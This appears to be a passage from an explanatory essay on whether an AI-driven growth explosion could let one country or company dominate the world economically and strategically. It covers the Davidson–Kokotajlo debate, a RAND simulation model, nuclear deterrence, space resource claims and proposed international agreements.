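Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has another reason for thinking the past is a poor guide. He argued in a discussion with Davidson that human engineers need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader's research ran 100 times faster than normal, a six-month delay would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and any copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with invention.

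Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be huge during an intelligence explosion, perhaps equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up. But he thought that once the software feedback loop faded, followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful industry by the time the followers' AI was as good.

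### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, models this dispute mathematically. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware such as chips and data centres. Some versions also track the gap in other capital.

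The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has ended, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the lead lasts:

change in technology gap = λx · x + β · z

change in deployment gap = ρ · x + λz · z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap, the difference in how widely the two sides use AI. The technology gap shrinks through copying and catch-up if λx is negative, and widens if λx is positive because better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh them. Market saturation and imitation shrink the deployment gap, so λz is always negative in the simulations. The other two terms link the gaps. β measures how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

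The lead fades only if λx is negative and λx · λz is greater than β · ρ. For example, if each gap would shrink on its own at a rate of 0.2 a year, the lead lasts whenever β · ρ is more than 0.04. Feedbacks β and ρ that are each slightly stronger than 0.2 are therefore enough to sustain the lead, even though technology keeps leaking to the follower.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips and data centres can run, but it can spend its higher income on more of them. It then uses more AI, learns more and earns more. If this reinvestment is strong enough, the shortage helps the leader stay ahead, because the follower can't afford to keep up.

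Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to higher productivity. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start level, the leader's income per person has to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to reach that ratio within the twenty years.

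| Head start | Investment response | Lead fades | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |

In the remaining simulations, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold by year twenty. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

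These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities that a real lead would last. He drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which means about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that AI progress reinforces itself. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without this assumption, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap, 80 of them because of reinvestment in hardware. The upper limit for λx also comes from Forethought's work on the software feedback loop, combined with Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying by the follower. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that the loop would be strong enough.

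It is more useful for comparing the ways a lead could last. According to the published summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. Sytsma also tested what happened if a follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but only 12 per cent of cases with it. Weaker measures generally worked better when the follower took them earlier.

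The model doesn't settle two of the main objections to Forethought's case. It doesn't explicitly include trade in goods, so it can't show whether sales abroad would move production to other countries. Its main version also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, which excludes the weak links that lead many economists to expect slower growth.

### Could a single company do it?

A company might find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, because it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. Davidson thinks the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating AI research before anyone else, then extend it by buying most of the world's computing power or lobbying for favourable regulation.

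The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and still has nine months of its lead left. If that capital doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, it would end with about $1.7 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fall short.

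A reader asked why Davidson had used the doubling time just after AGI, when growth would later be much faster. Davidson had reasoned that once other companies had AGI, the rest of the world would build more machines than the leader and learn more from building them. He now accepted that much smarter AI could learn more from each machine. The company would therefore need fast-doubling robots by the time the software feedback loop faded out, rather than as soon as it reached AGI, which would give it better AI and more time for experiments. The reader added that the capital need not double every month from the beginning. If its growth rate doubled after every three doublings, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough.

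Davidson added a note to his essay saying that he now found the company's success more plausible. In the discussion, he suggested that the most likely route involved a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time of one month that continued to fall. That capital would have to double almost eleven times to pass $400 trillion. This would take nearly eleven months at a constant doubling time of one month, which is longer than the six-month lead, but about four months with the reader's rate of acceleration.

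Kokotajlo was more confident that a company with a six-month lead could outgrow everyone else. It could sell software, drugs and entertainment to the rest of the world, then use the money to buy raw materials and labour for its first robot factories. He also put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop nanotechnology within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent.

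Davidson mainly doubted whether existing companies would cooperate. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a competitor. Kokotajlo answered that the AI company could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson thought reproducing ASML's machines would take many months even with the suppliers' help.

He still thinks the company would probably fail for economic reasons, though he is less confident than before. The company would need its robots to double in number every month when the race begins, whereas even fast-growing products have taken about two years to double in the past.

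## Would economic dominance amount to control, and what could prevent it?

A country that produced most of the world's output would not automatically control everyone else. In Forethought's essay, Davidson uses Bostrom's standard of complete world domination but sets aside military action by or against the leader. In practice, governments might attack a country whose economy was pulling ahead, and those that fell behind might use their weapons to resist its demands.

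### Nuclear weapons and the limits of wealth

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put this objection to Davidson. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US can dominate neither. Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large population and an advanced economy to resist a powerful enemy. Now even a poor state can do so if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Winter-Levy concluded that as long as this deterrent holds, even explosive growth would give the leader only limited power over nuclear-armed rivals.

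Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but said that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and could probably remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point. He called this more speculative, but noted that his argument concerns the limits of technology, including tiny machines that double in number every month. Another reader suggested that the leader could move most of its industry into space, so that a nuclear attack on its home territory would no longer be decisive. Both replies apply only late in the process, so a country with 70 per cent of world output but no such technology would still have to fear retaliation.

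But deterrence protects only nuclear-armed states and the allies they are willing to defend. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others could not deter the leader this way. Even a nuclear power can credibly threaten nuclear war only over things it cares about intensely. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that disputes between nuclear powers depend on which side is willing to run the greater risk of escalation. A government might risk nuclear war to keep its territory, but is unlikely to do so over patents or a mining claim on an asteroid. The leader could therefore win most lesser disputes without achieving complete domination.

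### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, discussed three ways to remove a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences against the surviving missiles. They expect AI to help with all three, but doubt that it would give an attacker enough certainty.

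A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still suffer a catastrophe. If the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, its chance of destroying them all would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 95 per cent would require a 99.95 per cent chance against each target. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets, because a rehearsal would look like the start of a war.

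Defenders can cheaply make an attacker less certain of preventing retaliation. Decoys and netting over roads make mobile launchers harder to find, and neither requires advanced AI. Command networks have backups, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country. Missile defence is also very expensive. The US has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

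Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could change the relative costs of missiles and interceptors by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors loses the spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage reverses.

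This example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only about tenfold, which would bring the two sides level. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious, because research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too, since engineering and testing account for much of their price. Robots could reduce costs further, as Forethought expects, but a rival could still respond with cheap decoys instead of more missiles.

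The speed of progress may matter more than the cost. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an illustration, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. At that pace, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two, and by 2040 sensing technology would be about fifty years beyond the level expected when the newest planned US submarines retire.

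Countermeasures would also improve faster if the other side had comparable AI. Today's open-weight models trail the best ones by only a few months, which might give a rival time to adapt. But Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it stopped its technology from spreading. Doing so would probably keep its rivals' AI well behind too, so the nuclear objection is weakest in the scenario that Davidson's economic argument requires.

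Winter-Levy accepts that AI could advance faster than rivals respond, leaving those rivals vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors, but perhaps not if it only got better at analysing data it already collected. He and Lalwani still doubt that a president would stake the country on an untested system. The US did not use its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union.

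Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Some argue that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would be devastating, so destroying the rest would achieve little. Others see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think that being able to limit the damage would make the leader's threats more believable. If the second group is right, AI could give the leader more power over its rivals long before the leader could disarm them completely.

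### A reason to attack early

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack while it still can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a defensive technology could provoke such an attack. A country with an effective missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its enemies might attack before the shield was ready.

Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt AI progress in a simple case with one leader and one country that is permanently behind. If the benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because war would harm it more than waiting. If a small lead in AI quickly becomes a decisive advantage, the weaker country could be better off attacking before that happens.

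The belief that AI will give one country decisive dominance can be dangerous even if it is wrong. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race would create serious security risks for the US if countries believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the US to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country leads. Pimpale likewise expects that governments that doubt their deterrents will build more weapons and leave less time for launch decisions, even before anyone can carry out a successful first strike.

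In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr doubts this would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the US nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when the other was close enough to superintelligence to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might misread what it saw.

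Mazarr also expects AI to improve through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer a chance of absolute dominance. That makes a sudden panic less likely, but it doesn't refute Davidson, because a country can outgrow its rivals gradually if it keeps its lead while growth accelerates. At Forethought's initial doubling time of about a year, its rivals might have years to see this coming. They could use that time to catch up or negotiate, but also to prepare for war. Kokotajlo thought even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow the world, but only if nobody attacked it, and a strong blockade might stop it too.

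### Claims in space

A leader that avoided war could still lose its advantage once other countries caught up. Davidson's Grabbing New Resources Argument describes how it might make the advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials allowed. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the Earth's share at two-billionths, but the correct figure is about one two-billionth.)

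Suppose better technology has given one country 90 per cent of world output. That country would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and the others would then catch up. But if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others could match its technology and still have, together, only a ninth as much energy and material. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. They think Russia remains powerful largely because of the land it gained.

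This argument explains how a country could keep a dominant position, but not how it could reach one. The claim that a country with 60 per cent of output could take over 90 per cent of space resources is much stronger, and Davidson leaves it open. Other countries might see what they stood to lose and insist on their 40 per cent. But they might also trust the leader's promise to respect their sovereignty, or arrive too late to claim much.

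The head start a leader needs depends on how fast industry grows in space. Suppose two sides begin with industries in the ratio 60 to 40, both double at the same rate, and neither blocks the other. If they start together, the leader ends with 60 per cent of the resources. To end with 90 per cent, the leader must increase its advantage sixfold, to a ratio of 9 to 1, which requires a head start of about 2.6 doublings. That is about two years and seven months if industry doubles every year, or about eleven weeks if it doubles every month.

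Davidson suggested to Kokotajlo that other countries could use their income to buy the technology to reach space. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would keep its best technology for itself and refuse to sell anything that would help other countries compete. If he is right, profits from trade would not protect those countries' share.

### Rules for space, chips and AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree on rules for space before any country can take most of its resources. The rules could ban ownership of those resources or require UN approval for each claim. If exclusive claims clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and note that the last one has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

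They also suggest rules that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Governments might accept such limits more readily because they would give up nothing now. But the second trigger could come late, because a space economy that doubled every month would grow from 1 per cent of the Earth's to the same size in less than seven months.

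On Earth, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. A host government could then physically stop a foreign company or ally from using a data centre on its territory. They also want many people and countries to have access to frontier AI, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Davidson thinks a country seeking dominance would have to stop its technology from spreading, so wide access would weaken it. But a company could sell access to older models while using much better ones itself, so access would have to include models close to the best.

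Another proposal is to train AI to refuse to help people seize extreme power, even by legal means. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for example, how AI should respond if the US president gives an order that may conflict with the Constitution. Refusals could stop an official who can use the AI but can't change it, but they would be much less useful against a government or company that could train a more obedient version, unless outsiders could check which version it was using.

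### A deal before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose that the US and China agree in advance that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Both options give the same share on average, but the gamble has an 80 per cent chance of leaving the country with nothing. Most of what a government wants for its people also requires far less than the whole world. If the economy grew 100-fold, a fifth of it would be 20 times today's world output.

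Suppose a country values a share *s* of the world at √*s*, so that each additional part is worth less than the last. A 20 per cent chance of everything is then worth 0.2, the same as a guaranteed share of 4 per cent. An 80 per cent chance is worth the same as a guaranteed 64 per cent. If one country has a 20 per cent chance and its rival has an 80 per cent chance, any split that gives them more than 4 and 64 per cent respectively leaves both better off.

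But if each country believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent, and no split can satisfy both. This could prevent a deal in practice, since according to Mazarr, US officials and AI leaders assume the US is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts do not expect to fall decisively behind. A government that cares mainly about its rank might also reject a smaller share, however rich that share would make it.

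Even if both sides agreed, the winner would later have little reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such a promise credible is "very challenging". They hope AI can help, for example by enforcing a treaty that limits what each country's automated military will do. But countries need the agreement before they know who will win, and AI that both sides trust to enforce it may come too late. A game-theoretic report from RAND also suggests that countries will have an incentive to speed up as long as they expect a first-mover advantage.

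The promise to share power would be more believable if the weaker country could punish the winner for breaking it. A secure second-strike capability or control over an essential part of the chip supply chain would help. An agreement might therefore need to protect the nuclear deterrent of whichever country lost the race.

### The risk of a strong democratic lead

Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals conflict with one another. To avoid dangerously fast progress, they suggest that a leading power, such as the US and its allies, build a strong enough lead to take precautions during the most dangerous period without fear that a rival would overtake it. But Davidson thinks this same group of countries is the most likely to outgrow the rest of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise a similar conflict within countries, where merging all AGI development into one project could reduce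 pressure to cut corners on safety but also concentrate power.

Spreading chips among democracies would prevent one of them from dominating the others, but it would not reassure China, which could see the policy as preparation for dominance by a US-led bloc. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the leader should promise to share power and benefits. Their plan for a safe lead therefore depends on a commitment that they find hard to make credible.

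Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the US invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. He also wants the US to protect its infrastructure and prepare to recover from AI-enabled attacks. This approach would threaten China less than a strong US lead, but it would also leave the US less time to slow down if its AI became dangerous.

Using a short lead early might avoid some of this conflict. While industry doubles only about once a year, the leader could spend a three-month lead on safety tests and give up little industrial power. Once industry doubled every month, the same lead would give the leader a much larger industrial advantage, and a government would find that much harder to give up.
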